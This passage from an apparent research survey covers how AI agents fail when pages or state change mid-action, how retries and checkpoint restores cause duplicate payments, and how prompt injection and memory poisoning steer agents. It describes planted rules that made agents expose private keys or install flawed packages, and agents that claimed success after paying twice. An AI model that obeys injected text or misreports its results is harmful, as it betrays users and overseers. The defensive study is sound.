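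- **State integrity monitoring** looks for risky pairs of tool calls. GPT-4o reads the tool descriptions in advance and marks the pairs that could form a check and a use. If the agent is about to complete such a pair, the software stops it and alerts the user. The monitor detected 25% of the vulnerable sequences supplied with AgentDojo, but only 14% of those the agent planned itself.
- **Tool fusing** combines a risky pair into a single tool, so that the software runs both operations without consulting the model in between. In the Slack tasks, this cut the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

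With all three defences in place, the share of executed runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%.

The 12% is hard to reconcile with the other figures, because 56 of 66 tasks is 85%, and the agent made vulnerable plans for 55 of them. Lilienthal and Hong do not explain how they counted the executed runs. They may have counted only those that the monitor flagged. If it caught 14% of about 55 vulnerable runs, it flagged about eight, which is 12% of 66. In that case, the improvement was a drop from about eight flagged runs to about five, and neither figure includes the many vulnerable runs that the monitor missed.

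Tool fusing had the clearest effect, but it has two limits. Lilienthal and Hong describe the fused operations as atomic, although something could still change in the remaining 0.07 seconds. Fusing also prevents the model from reading the first result before the second operation runs. That is acceptable if the task is to look up a channel's address and post a prepared message there, but not if the task is to read Dana's message and reply only if it seems urgent, because the model has to judge the message first.

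### When the same click reaches a different button

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, studied agents that use a web browser. They define Bind(a, s) as the element or value that action *a* refers to when the page is in state *s*. An agent is vulnerable when both of these conditions hold:

page at check ≠ page at use

Bind(action, page at check) ≠ Bind(action, page at use)

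For example, an agent looks at a news site and decides to click "Continue Reading". While the model is working, a subscription box loads over the button. The agent clicks the point it had chosen, but the click lands on "Subscribe Now". Jiang and colleagues found a natural example on the Forbes homepage, where an advertisement loaded late and covered part of the area a reader would click.

They built a benchmark called DynWeb, with nine artificial cases and five on real websites, covering three types of change:

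| Type of change | Built cases | Real cases |
|---|---|---|
| Layout: elements appear, move or cover others | Subscription pop-up, rotating advertisements, late-loading advertisement | Rotating promotions on eBay and Amazon |
| Data: a value changes but the layout does not | Ticket price, share price, remaining stock, auction bid | Apple's share price, Bitcoin's price, a shared spreadsheet |
| Expiry: a step is valid only for a limited time | One-time password, CAPTCHA | None |

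Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents. Seven failed all 14 cases. The other three, Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use, passed the five layout cases and failed the remaining nine.

The difference depends on how an agent identifies its target. Some agents click at screen coordinates, so if the layout shifts, the click may land on something else. Others refer to an element through the page's internal structure. That reference still works if the element moves, and if the element disappears, the action usually fails instead of hitting another target. What the agent reads matters less. The agent Midscene reads the page's structure but clicks by coordinates, and it failed every layout case.

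Programs that work with files can use a similar defence by opening a file once and continuing to use that open file, even if its name later refers to something else. Neither method helps if the contents change, which is why element references made no difference in the data cases.

The built pages change on fixed schedules, so the results show that agents can fail in these ways but don't measure how often they do on ordinary websites. Some of the real cases are also very strict. In the share-price task, the price updates every few seconds and the agent fails if it reports a price that has since changed, so a person reading the price aloud could fail too.

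Expiry is partly a problem of speed. An agent may know exactly when a password expires and still be too slow to enter it. Looking again just before acting can't solve this if the screen changes faster than the model can choose an action. In that case, Su and colleagues point out, no observation will still be valid when the action arrives.

### Checking the page just before acting

Jiang and colleagues propose a defence called pre-execution validation, which monitors the page while the model is choosing an action. It records new and deleted elements, changes to text and certain attributes, and changes in the size of visible elements. Just before the agent acts, the software checks this record. If the record is empty, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the software cancels the action and tells the user that the page has changed.

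They added this defence to a sample agent published by OpenAI and ran each of the 14 cases ten times, counting a case as a failure if even one run went wrong. The unprotected agent failed all 14 cases, and so did a version whose instructions warned it about page updates. The agent with validation failed none.

The defence added less than 0.05 seconds to each cycle. It left a gap of about 0.13 seconds between the final check and the action, compared with roughly 10 seconds of planning. In 2,000 further trials with page changes meant to fall within that gap, five succeeded.

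The perfect score counts only wrong actions, and every case contained a change, so an agent that refused to act after any change would also get a perfect score. Cancelling a login because the password has expired prevents an error but doesn't log the user in. Jiang and colleagues don't report how many tasks the protected agent completed or how often harmless changes stopped it. They acknowledge that moving parts of a page, such as advertisements that refresh, can cause unnecessary pauses. The monitor ignores some cosmetic changes, such as a new background colour, but it doesn't test whether a change matters to the task.

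### False alarms on pages that keep changing

Xu proposes a similar check for desktop agents. Before each click, the software takes a new screenshot and compares it with the one the model used. If the area around the click differs too much, or more than 0.2% of the pixels elsewhere have changed, the software cancels the click. It also checks for new windows with suspicious titles.

In 30 trials without an attacker, the check raised no false alarms. But those trials took place on a quiet desktop, where less than 0.04% of the pixels changed.

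Su and colleagues tried this check on 49 tasks with pages that change by themselves, including dashboards, rotating images and games. The agent's success rate fell from 39.5% to 33.3% with the large model and from 34.7% to 32.0% with the smaller one. They explain that comparing pixels cannot distinguish a harmless refresh from a change that makes a click wrong. On OSWorld, where the screen changes less, the check did not reduce success.

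Su and colleagues' system, NightWatch, uses a small vision model to monitor the screen. When something changes, the model answers fixed questions, such as whether a new dialog has appeared or whether the element the agent is about to click is still in place. Depending on the answers, NightWatch can interrupt the agent's reasoning or cancel its next action. It can also signal when a page has finished loading, so the agent doesn't have to wait for a fixed time.

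With NightWatch, the large model succeeded on 44.2% of the changing-page tasks, while the smaller one stayed at 34.7%. Differences of this size are uncertain, because the ordinary agent scored 33.3% instead of 39.5% when Su and colleagues rebuilt it in their own software and ran it separately. That 6.2-point difference is as large as the apparent harm from the pixel check.

The effect on individual actions is larger. The target had changed before 15.9% of the agent's targeted actions when NightWatch could not cancel actions, compared with 3.6% when it could.

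### The changing ticket price

One of the DynWeb cases tests what should count as a stale action. The user asks the agent to buy a plane ticket if it costs no more than $600. The page shows a price of $500, and the agent decides to buy, but the price rises to $700 while the model is working. The purchase button hasn't moved and still does the same thing, so the click reaches the intended button even though the ticket no longer meets the user's condition.

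Jiang and colleagues count this purchase as a failure, but it fits their formal condition poorly, because the click refers to the button and the price is only the agent's reason for clicking. One could say that Bind includes the price, since it can refer to a value as well as an element.

*From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) offers a better way to describe the case. It distinguishes a version conflict, where something the agent read has changed, from a decision conflict, where the change has removed the justification for the action. In the paper's example, an agent with permission to refund up to £100 proposes an £80 refund for a defective product and is waiting for approval.

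| Change during the wait | Is the refund still justified? | What the software should do |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's display name changes | Yes | Update the name and continue |
| The limit falls to £90 | Yes | Continue |
| The record now says there is no defect | No | Have the agent reconsider |
| The limit falls to £50 | No | Block the refund |
| Another worker issues the refund | No | Block the refund |

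All five are version conflicts, but only the last three are also decision conflicts. The plane ticket's rise from $500 to $700 is both, whereas a rise to $550 would be only a version conflict. Pre-execution validation would stop the purchase in either case.

A stale action is better defined as one that was justified at the check but is no longer justified at the use. This definition covers both the ticket price and the moved button, because part of the justification for a click is that it will reach the right target. Su and colleagues define stale actions in much the same way, but the questions NightWatch uses before a click mostly concern the small area around it, so the system could miss a price displayed elsewhere on the page.

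*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of check on 16 database operations, such as deleting a file or granting someone access. In each trial, the researchers could change the data between the agent's read and its write. Checking the record's version number blocked 80% of the writes that were still safe, while checking the conditions that made the write safe, such as whether approval was still in force, blocked none. Neither check let through an unsafe write, as long as the list of conditions was complete.

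Zheng and colleagues also tested five hazards that the listed conditions did not cover, including an expired approval. The condition check missed all five, while the version check caught three. A broad check like the version check causes more false alarms, but it can catch dangers that nobody anticipated.

The timing of the check matters as much as what it covers. When Zheng and colleagues forced a change between a separate check and the write, 45.5% of all writes were unsafe, the same as with no check. When changes arrived at random times, at most 0.2% of writes were unsafe with the separate check, because the gap between the check and the write was so short. A separate check therefore protects well against accidents but does not guarantee safety.

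To guarantee that the agent pays at most $600 for the ticket, the shop would have to check the price as part of the purchase. An Ethereum contract can check a price and make the payment in the same transaction, but a click on a web page can't include a price condition. Jiang and colleagues suggest that browsers could let agents attach such conditions to their actions.

Someone also has to write the conditions. Lyu and colleagues had developers specify them in advance, and their tests used fixed rules with no language model. The ticket request includes its limit, but many requests do not. A user who asks for a convenient time to call Dana may not be able to list everything that would make a time inconvenient.

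### Newer models and values they have already seen

Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026), in *EnvOS*, tested three newer models on simulated office tasks. The agent first saw a value, such as the location of a clinic appointment or the limit on an insurance payment. The software then changed that value without announcing it. The agent could always return to the original page and see the new value. In some runs, the software also gave the agent extra information just before the final step:

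| Task and model | No extra information | Reminder and link | Current value shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic booking, Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 16 | 2 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Insurance claim, Claude Opus 5 | 10 of 10 | Not tested | 10 of 10 |
| Insurance claim, Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 of 10 | Not tested | 9 of 10 |
| Insurance claim, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 10 | Not tested | 5 of 10 |

Claude Opus 5 failed every clinic booking without help, but it approved every insurance claim correctly because it looked up the policy again by itself. The wording of the tasks may explain the difference, since the insurance instructions referred to the policy in force at the time of approval and the clinic instructions had no similar hint. A capable model can evidently recheck a value, but it doesn't always do so when the task requires it.

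Showing Opus 5 the current location worked far better than reminding it to check, and the difference remains statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Sonnet 5's improvement is significant on its own, but not after that correction.

In these tasks, the gap between observing and acting spans several steps, not just the few seconds before a click. Comparing the latest screenshot with the current screen would miss the problem, because the outdated value comes from a page the agent visited earlier.

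*When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026) describes a benchmark that isolates this problem in 40 question-answering tasks. The agent reads a file in which the test software has altered a fact, and the software then immediately restores the correct text. The agent fails if it relies on the wrong version still in its history.

Current information also helps after a check has blocked an action. Zheng and colleagues tested how four small models responded when a change had made their proposed write unsafe. When the models received only a notice that the version had changed and a possibly outdated copy of the data, they retried the write in 48.2% of cases. When they received a current copy instead, the figure fell to 26.6%. When they also received the failed condition and the current value, it fell to 1.6%.

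## Retries by an agent that does not repeat itself exactly

Software can also make an agent's records out of date by replacing them with an older copy. In the earlier example, a restored agent had no record of its calendar event and might create another. This return to a saved state, called a checkpoint restore, is a common way to recover from a crash, but it does not undo anything outside the agent. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents' memory and state, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works.

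Ordinary software also risks repeating an action, and the standard solution works only if the second request carries the same identifier as the first.

### Why ordinary software can retry safely

Suppose a program sends a bank a request to transfer $500 and gets no reply. As with a timed-out call on the Internet Computer, the program can't determine whether the payment went through, so both retrying and giving up are risky.

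An idempotency key removes the dilemma. It is an identifier sent with a request so that the receiver can recognise a repeat and not perform it twice:

1. The program creates a key, saves it, and sends it with the request.
2. The bank makes the transfer and stores the key with the result.
3. The reply gets lost, so the program sends the same request with the same key.
4. The bank finds the key, makes no second transfer, and returns the stored result.

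If the first request never arrived, the bank finds no key in step 4 and makes the transfer then. Li (2026) proves in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* that repeating a request with the same key until a reply arrives performs the action exactly once, provided the receiver acts on each key at most once and returns the original result for repeats. This protection lasts only as long as the receiver keeps the key.

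The key can be a random number, a code computed from the request's contents, or a label for the task and step. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) uses the label "run-42/step-9" as an example and says the second attempt must send the same key as the first. Ordinary software can easily do this because it saves a random key and computes the other kinds from the same data each time.

### Why an agent's second request may differ

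To generate each token, a language model calculates how probable every possible token is, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how much chance is involved. At zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same input should always give the same output, though in practice it often doesn't.

One reason an agent may not repeat itself exactly is that computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers matters. If a computer keeps three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A small rounding difference can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks, and all the later text depends on that choice.

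Rounding would be harmless here if the additions always happened in the same order. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), drawing on work by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, explains that servers process requests in batches and that the size of a batch can change the order, so a response can depend on how many other people are using the model. *The Unseen Variable* describes the company's test of a large open model, which gave 80 different responses to the same prompt, sent 1,000 times at zero temperature. When the calculations did not depend on the batch, all 1,000 responses were identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% from enforcing this consistency.

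Even then, identical output requires identical input. After a timeout, the agent's history contains a new error message, and the model writes a new request from that changed history. Pan's *Exactly-Once Was Hard Before Your Agent Could Retry Itself* (2026) points out that the model may reword an argument, round a number differently or add a field. If the software computes the key from the request's contents, the key changes too, and the receiver treats the retry as a new request.

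Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, had six models attempt each of 19 tasks ten times at a temperature of 1.0. On a scale from 0 to 1, similarity between their tool sequences averaged 0.87, but agreement between their arguments averaged 0.69. The differences in arguments had no detectable effect on whether the agents succeeded, since many were as trivial as "Alice" and "alice". But a trivial difference is enough to change a key computed from the text of the arguments. The runs were separate attempts by models that are no longer current, so they don't show how often a retry would differ today.

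### A transfer repeated after a restore

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how an agent that retries a request with different details can pay twice. A user asks an agent to send $500 to Bob. The agent makes up a random reference number, which the bank uses to detect duplicates, and the transfer succeeds. The agent then contacts a receipt service, and a malformed response crashes it. The software restores the agent to a checkpoint from before the transfer. The agent requests the transfer again with a new reference number, the bank finds no match, and Bob ends up with $1,000. In the paper, Bob controls the receipt service and causes the crash on purpose, but an accidental crash would have the same result.

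The researchers tested this with Claude Code, running the open model Qwen3-32B and using Claude Code's built-in restore feature. They simulated the outside services, including a bank that checked reference numbers, and placed each checkpoint just before the irreversible action. All ten runs with a restore produced a duplicate, and none of the ten runs without a restore did.

The comparison is good evidence that restoring a checkpoint causes the repeated payment, but weaker evidence for the paper's explanation that agents, unlike traditional programs, fail to send identical requests. An ordinary program would also pay twice if it created a random reference number after the checkpoint and lost it in the restore. Ordinary software avoids this by saving the number where a restore cannot erase it. An agent's software could do the same, but it would also have to make sure the model's second request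 used the saved number.

Zheng, Yang and colleagues also surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found that none guaranteed that a tool call would take effect exactly once. Their counts add up to at least 45 reported issues. In LangGraph, tools ran again when a task resumed, and a maintainer acknowledged that this would be hard to fix. CrewAI users reported emails sent twice, and users of the automation service n8n reported repeated charges. Google warns in the documentation for its agent-building kit that rewinding a session can't undo effects outside it. Some of the issues have other causes, such as tools that run again after a user approves them or agents that work in parallel, so the survey shows that duplicate actions are a widespread complaint but not how often restores cause them.

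A restore can also bring back a single-use approval that the agent has already used, so the server that accepts approvals should keep its own record of used approvals.

### A delayed record and an erased one

The repeated transfer resembles the textbook withdrawal theft, but the record is missing for a different reason:

| Step | Textbook theft | Restored transfer |
|---|---|---|
| First payment | The contract pays 100 ether | The bank sends $500 |
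| Record of the payment | The contract has not written it yet | The agent had it, but the restore erased it |
| Start of the second run | While the first run waits for its external call | After the first run has ended |
| What the second run reads | A credit that is still 100 | A history that contains no transfer |
| Result | A second payment | A second payment |
| Afterwards | The first run resumes and clears the credit | Nothing puts the missing entry back |

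In both cases, the second run pays again because it finds no record of the first payment, either because the contract has not written it yet or because the agent no longer has it.

This changes which defences work, because a reentrancy lock blocks a second run only while the first is open, and here the first has ended. The restore would undo a lock kept in the agent's own state, and the crash could leave a lock kept elsewhere shut, as can happen on the Internet Computer. Recording the payment before making it helps only if the record survives the restore, like the journal that Internet Computer programmers keep.

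The conflict test for callbacks would not detect the problem either, because these two runs already happen one after the other. (Applying the test here is again an extrapolation.)

The agent has one advantage over the contract. The bank's records are correct throughout, so the agent's software could check them before paying again.

### An agent without a record of its wallet

Losing a record can also cause a mistake that doesn't involve repeating an action. On 22 February 2026, according to ForkLog, an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde announced that it had tried to send someone four dollars but had sent its entire holdings of a cryptocurrency instead. OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), an entry in the organisation's incident monitor, values the tokens at $441,000.

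The agent's developer, Nik Pash, writing as pashpashpash, explains the failure in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*. Strangers had created a token in the agent's name and given it 5% of the supply. The agent learned of the gift in an earlier conversation but did not save this information to a file. Then a tool call with an overlong name made the conversation impossible to load. The software was supposed to save important facts before shortening a long conversation, but it had no such step for a crash.

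Pash started a new session and had the agent read its old transcripts. The agent relearned its habit of buying tokens and giving them to people who asked for money, but not that it already owned some. When someone asked for about $320, it bought roughly $300 worth of tokens, checked its balance only afterwards, and found 52 million. It assumed it had just bought all of them and sent them all.

ChainCatcher passes on another explanation, that the agent misplaced a decimal point and sent a thousand times too much. Pash's account is the developer's own reconstruction, but it seems more likely, because the agent sent its whole balance and a decimal error would match that amount only by coincidence.

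The agent read the correct, current balance but did not have the balance from before the purchase, so checking the wallet beforehand would have prevented the mistake. The blockchain's rollback gave no protection, because the transfer completed without an error.

### Replay or fork

Zheng, Yang and colleagues propose a system, also called ACRFence, that would sit between the agent and its tools and log every irreversible call. After a restore, a small language model would compare each new call with the log. It would ignore details that normally change between runs, such as reference numbers and times, and compare those that show the call's purpose, such as the amount and the recipient.

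If the new call means the same as an old one, the system replays the old result without running the tool. For example, if the restored agent requests the $500 transfer to Bob with a new reference number, the system returns the bank's original confirmation. If the call means something different, such as a transfer to Carol, the system blocks it and shows the earlier entry. It lets the call through only after someone explicitly declares a fork, a new line of work that departs from the original. People often restore an agent to try a different approach, and declaring a fork allows them to do so.

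The researchers had not implemented or evaluated the system when they published the proposal. They acknowledge that the comparing model could misjudge a call and that an attacker could fool it.

Recorded runs show how difficult the comparison can be. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, studied agents that write code for simulated shopping, email and other services. Sometimes the code failed after some of its actions had taken effect, and the agent rewrote it and carried on. In a sample of 143 such recoveries, 30 did lasting harm, and the estimated rate for the larger collection was 24.6%. Twenty of the 30 repeated an action. The others deleted something or did something wrong for the first time, such as ordering the wrong product.

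Trofimov and Novikov then worked out how well the software would have recognised repeats by comparing the contents of calls. Depending on how strict the comparison was, it would have caught every harmful action in 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful recoveries. But in 30 recoveries, most of them harmless, it would also have mistaken actions that the task required for repeats. For example, an agent might need to add the same product again after emptying its cart. A language model might judge such cases better than a fixed rule, but that is untested. The sample consists mostly of older models and shopping tasks.

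Another approach avoids the comparison by reusing the model's original requests. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that saves every model response and tool result. When it returns an agent to a checkpoint, it supplies the saved results for the earlier steps, so their effects don't happen a second time. Everything after the checkpoint runs live, so a payment made after it could still be repeated.

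*Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes reusing saved results up to the failure. In the $500 example, the agent would receive its own transfer request and the bank's reply from the log. The proposal also uses an idempotency key, based on the task's identifier, in case the crash comes after the bank acts but before the software saves the reply. But replaying everything may bring back whatever caused the crash. Lobstar Wilde's old conversation, for example, failed every time the software tried to load it.

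### Checking what happened before trying again

Before it retries an action, the agent's software can usually check with the outside service whether the action took effect. In August 2026, Mansoor, Phadke and Rana tested this in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*. After an unclear result, their software waits briefly and checks whether the intended change is in place. It repeats the call, with the same idempotency key, only if the check finds the change missing.

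They used a small Gemini model at zero temperature and two simulated tasks. One was to activate a customer's account and send a single welcome message, and the other was to record an invoice. The simulator introduced timeouts, delayed updates, partly completed actions and conflicts at three levels of frequency. At the high level, for instance, the chance of a timeout was 35%. With 25 runs for each combination of task, level and method, there were 300 runs in total:

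| Task and fault level | Success, plain retry | Success, checking first | Duplicates, plain retry | Duplicates, checking first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer, low | 92% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Customer, medium | 84% | 100% | 44% | 16% |
| Customer, high | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% |
| Invoice, low | 100% | 100% | 32% | 0% |
| Invoice, medium | 96% | 96% | 52% | 16% |
| Invoice, high | 96% | 100% | 76% | 20% |

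Checking before retrying reduced duplicates in every case. Mansoor and colleagues call all six reductions statistically significant, but by their own figures the two for the customer task at the low and medium levels narrowly miss the usual threshold. The comparison also favours their method, because they told the other agent to retry without checking and to leave out idempotency keys.

In a separate test on the customer task, an agent that checked but never retried succeeded about 80% of the time and created duplicates in 20% of runs. An agent that checked and then retried had a 72% success rate and a 28% duplicate rate, and one that retried without checking had rates of 58% and 42%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the check. Retrying repairs some failures, but it can also create duplicates, particularly when the check reads data that has not yet been updated.

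Li shows that checking whether a request took effect is not always enough to make a retry safe. Suppose a transfer request times out. It may have been lost, or it may still be in progress and take effect in an hour. Until then, every check gives the same answer in both cases. An agent that retries after ten minutes is right if the request was lost, but pays twice if it is still in progress. An agent that never retries fails to make the transfer if the request was lost. Checking can solve this only if there is a known limit on how long a request can take.

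Li measured the effect in 25,930 runs with nine recent models, using simulated services that recorded every action. When an action had succeeded and only the reply was lost, the six strongest models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, caused duplicates in 0.5% of runs, because they checked before retrying. When the original request was still in progress, the same models caused duplicates in 56% of runs. In 90% of all runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

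Waiting helps if the delay is short and predictable. With a constant delay of 90 seconds, software that waited two minutes before checking performed the action exactly once in 99% of runs. When delays varied from 40 seconds to two hours, software that waited an hour did so in only 84% of runs. Software that automatically attached idempotency keys did so in 94%, without the long wait.

### Keys the model doesn't have to remember

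Li also tested what happened when every service accepted idempotency keys. The overall share of runs with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. When the original request was still in progress, none of the 432 retries that reused the first key caused a duplicate. Agents changed the key in only two retries, and both caused duplicates. Most of the remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent no key the first time.

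This seems to contradict the claim by Zheng, Yang and colleagues that restored agents inevitably send a different request. The two probably differ because Li's agents still had their first attempt, including its key, in their history, and a restore can remove both. In an earlier study of simulated crashes, cited by Trofimov and Novikov, agents used a new key in 29 of 66 recoveries.

Weaker models can also choose the wrong key even when given the right one. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) gave models a valid key and the key of an unrelated operation. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in only 10 of 40 decisions when the prompt called the unrelated key a "Candidate recovery key", but in 39 when the prompt called it an "Alternative key string". Two stronger GPT-5.6 models chose correctly every time. In a small trial by Trofimov and Novikov, a model that had to label its own operations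 gave repeated operations new labels, so the labels did not detectably reduce harm.

It is therefore safer for the agent's software to create the key and save it outside the state that a restore replaces. The software must still recognise when two requests belong to the same operation. A step number can identify the operation if the restored agent follows the same steps, but the agent may take different ones. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* states that no controlled study has shown any one design to be reliable across different kinds of work.

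Preventing a duplicate also doesn't show whether the action happened. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Song Xu (2026) interrupted simulated tool calls at chosen points. Three simpler designs each repeated an action in 117 of 200 cases, while a design with keys, a saved log and a check of the outside service repeated none. Removing the check caused no duplicates, but the software then could not confirm that the action had taken effect in any of the 100 crashes that came after it. The full design handled about a seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one.

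MCP requires none of this. According to the NSA's May 2026 guidance, the protocol leaves idempotency to the underlying message format and message queues, so the responsibility falls on the client. In the July 2026 version, this affects more than error recovery because resuming a multi round-trip request is itself a retry, as TinyFish notes. The NSA recommends adding expiry times and replay protection to guard against delayed or duplicated messages. These measures can stop an old message from taking effect again, but they don't stop a retry by a restored agent, which writes a new message with a current time and a valid signature.

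## When text returned by a tool changes what the agent does next

In the withdrawal example, the attacker's code could decide when to call `withdrawAll`, or could call another public function instead, but it could not change what `withdrawAll` did. The lines ran as the programmer had written them, and the theft succeeded because of their order. Moving line 5 up is a reliable repair because no caller can change that order.

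An outside contract can influence its caller through the value it returns, as when dForce read an inflated price from a Curve pool. But the false price could only make dForce run code it already had.

An agent's model chooses each action after reading the results of earlier tool calls, so the steps aren't fixed in advance. Suppose the calendar agent lists Thursday's meetings, and a stranger has hidden an instruction in the description of one of them, an attack called prompt injection. If the model follows the instruction, its next tool call may be one that neither the user nor the developer intended.

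The tool that lists meetings has already returned when the agent acts on the text it supplied. Nothing has called back, and the list may be up to date. Unit 42's hostile server reached the model through sampling, but it could also have done so through an ordinary tool result. Chance can also change an agent's next step, but here an outsider chooses that step.

Most attempts at indirect prompt injection fail. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. Participants tried to make an agent do something harmful without leaving any sign of it in the final response. They succeeded 8,648 times, about 3% of the time, with rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models may do better, but an attacker who can try hundreds of times can still succeed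 at a low rate.

### An untrusted participant in the loop

*Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, a 2025 essay by Barath Raghavan and Bruce Schneier on Schneier on Security, argues that this weakness comes from how agents work, not from a particular bug. OODA stands for "observe, orient, decide, act", the cycle US Air Force colonel John Boyd used to describe a fighter pilot's decisions. Traditional uses of the idea assume that the observations are trustworthy. But an agent has to read web pages, documents and tool results that strangers may have written, because the useful information is there. An attacker can therefore supply some of the observations the agent bases its decisions on.

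A model receives all its input as one sequence of tokens, and nothing in the sequence marks which tokens have the authority to give instructions. According to the essay, the usual remedies are unlikely to fix this, because an attacker can copy the markers a developer puts around untrusted text, or claim a high rank if the model ranks instructions by authority.

The essay also claims that compromises accumulate in an agent's history. A summary of a poisoned conversation will include the poison, while deleting the history removes information the agent needs. The essay concludes that an agent can have only two of speed, intelligence and security. It also observes that the loops of different tools nest, interleave and race, which resembles the kinds of re-entry discussed above, but it doesn't develop the point.

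### Whether compromise accumulates

The essay gives no measurements, but later experiments make it possible to test its claim about history. In *MemHarmBench*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied what happens after an agent saves a planted rule in its memory. In one example, an expense record lists Northstar Travel as the recipient of a reimbursement, but an imported note contains a rule naming Harbor Clearing instead. The researchers delete the note, start a new session with the agent's memory intact, and request a routine expense summary.

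The experiment ran 288 cases three times with each of four combinations of agent and model. When an agent had saved a rule from outside content, it followed the rule in 59% to 76% of the later sessions, depending on the combination. In an average of 56% of these sessions, the agent made the attacker's choice while completing the task and showing no irregular behaviour.

These rates exclude cases in which the agent never saved the rule. The first session also asked the agent to adopt a working convention, which probably made saving more likely. After four unrelated sessions, the share of initially saved rules that still changed the agent's decision fell from 70% to 60% with GPT-5 and from 62.5% to 50% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

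This shows that a compromise can persist, but not that it grows. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) found one case in which it did. The researchers planted a rule in an agent's instruction file that told it to include code in new programs to expose the user's private key. Claude Haiku 4.5 obeyed in 6 of 10 trials in the first coding session and in all 10 in a later one. The researchers suggest that the model was less suspicious the second time because the project already contained a program with the harmful code.

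Other models followed planted rules less often in later sessions. GPT-5.2 obeyed the same rule in 3 of 10 trials at first and in none later, and it removed the rule from the file. Another planted rule told agents to install an outdated software package with known security flaws. Claude Opus 4.7 installed it in 7 of 10 trials and GPT-5.5 in 5 of 10 when this rule came first, but neither did after an earlier session with the key-exposing rule. These differences are rough because each sequence had only ten trials.

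Gadgil and colleagues placed the rules directly in the files. In their early attempts, they had difficulty getting an agent to rewrite its own instruction files by showing it outside text.

Summaries don't always preserve an attack. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) examines software that reads the user's request to decide what an agent may do. After a long conversation is summarised, the software reads the summary instead. The resulting permissions can name an attacker's account only if the summary kept it. Leaving the account out doesn't fully solve the problem, because the permissions may then be too loose to exclude it.

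An agent's history can therefore preserve a compromise and sometimes make it worse, as the essay argues. But the effect can also fade, and some models remove the cause.

### Writing the program before reading the data

A developer can partly restore the fixed program, which is the strongest reply to the essay. In CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, a model writes the whole program before the agent reads any untrusted data. CaMeL builds on a design the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023.

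Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, illustrate it with a short program much like this one, for a user who wants to tell Dana the time of a call:

```
messages = read_channel("general")
address  = extract("Dana's email address", messages)
send_email(address, "Our call is at 2:00 on Thursday")
```

A privileged model writes the program. It receives the user's request and the tool descriptions, but never the messages. In the second line, `extract` runs a quarantined model, which reads the messages but has no tools and can only return a value. Ordinary software, called the interpreter, runs the program and makes the tool calls.

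An instruction hidden in the messages can't add a fourth line, but it can still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address. CaMeL's interpreter therefore also labels each value with its source and with who may read it, and a value computed from others inherits their labels. Before each tool call, a policy checks the labels and could, for example, block sending anything to an address that came from an untrusted message.

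*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting property control-flow integrity. Outside data can influence which of the program's existing branches runs, but it cannot create a new one. Similarly, a false price can influence which branch a contract takes, but it cannot add a branch to the contract.

The program is still less dependable than a contract's code, because a model writes a new one for each request. CaMeLoT adds a check before the program runs. It translates the program into states and transitions, then uses a model checker to look for a path that breaks a rule, for example by disconnecting a computer without the required approval. If it finds one, the privileged model can revise the program. As with the simplified minter, this check is practical because the possible steps are known in advance. But CaMeLoT can reject safe programs, because it assumes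 a loop may repeat any number of times.

### What the fixed program costs

In the 2025 evaluation on AgentDojo, CaMeL was far more secure than defences that mark untrusted text or limit the available tools, with a fairly modest drop in completed tasks. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, note that two attacks counted as successful. One hardly qualifies, since the agent had only quoted hotel reviews containing the text the benchmark checked for.

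Later tests found a larger drop in task completion. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks in AgentDojo but completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks. The paper's own system completed 59.

Garby and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with its policies on and off. They compared it with Randori, their own agent, which also writes a program first. The results with GPT-5.2 were:

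| System | Harmless tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policies on | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| Randori | 36 of 48 | 2 of 432 |

The attack totals differ because some CaMeL runs did not finish. The policies blocked the remaining attack but also many legitimate tasks. Randori avoids much of this overblocking by letting the model approve particular uses of untrusted data when it writes the program, before it sees that data.

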